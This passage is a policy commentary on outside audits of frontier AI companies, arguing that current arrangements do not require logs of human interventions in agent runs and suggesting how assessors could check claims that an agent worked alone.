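In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If the scope covers only a model's behaviour, the assessor might have no right to ask who restarted a run.

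In the third arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what to check against.

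None of these arrangements appears to require a company to keep records of operators' interventions. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI does not appear to require them either. It calls for rigorous, documented evaluations of the most capable models, and a regulator could reasonably argue that this includes interventions, but the code does not state this explicitly.

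Assessors will therefore have to ask for the underlying records. They could pick one published result and request its full records, along with the access log for the agent's machine. They could then interview the on-call engineers one at a time and compare their answers with the logs. If the company kept no intervention log, assessors should report that, because without one the company has little basis for claiming that its agent worked alone.
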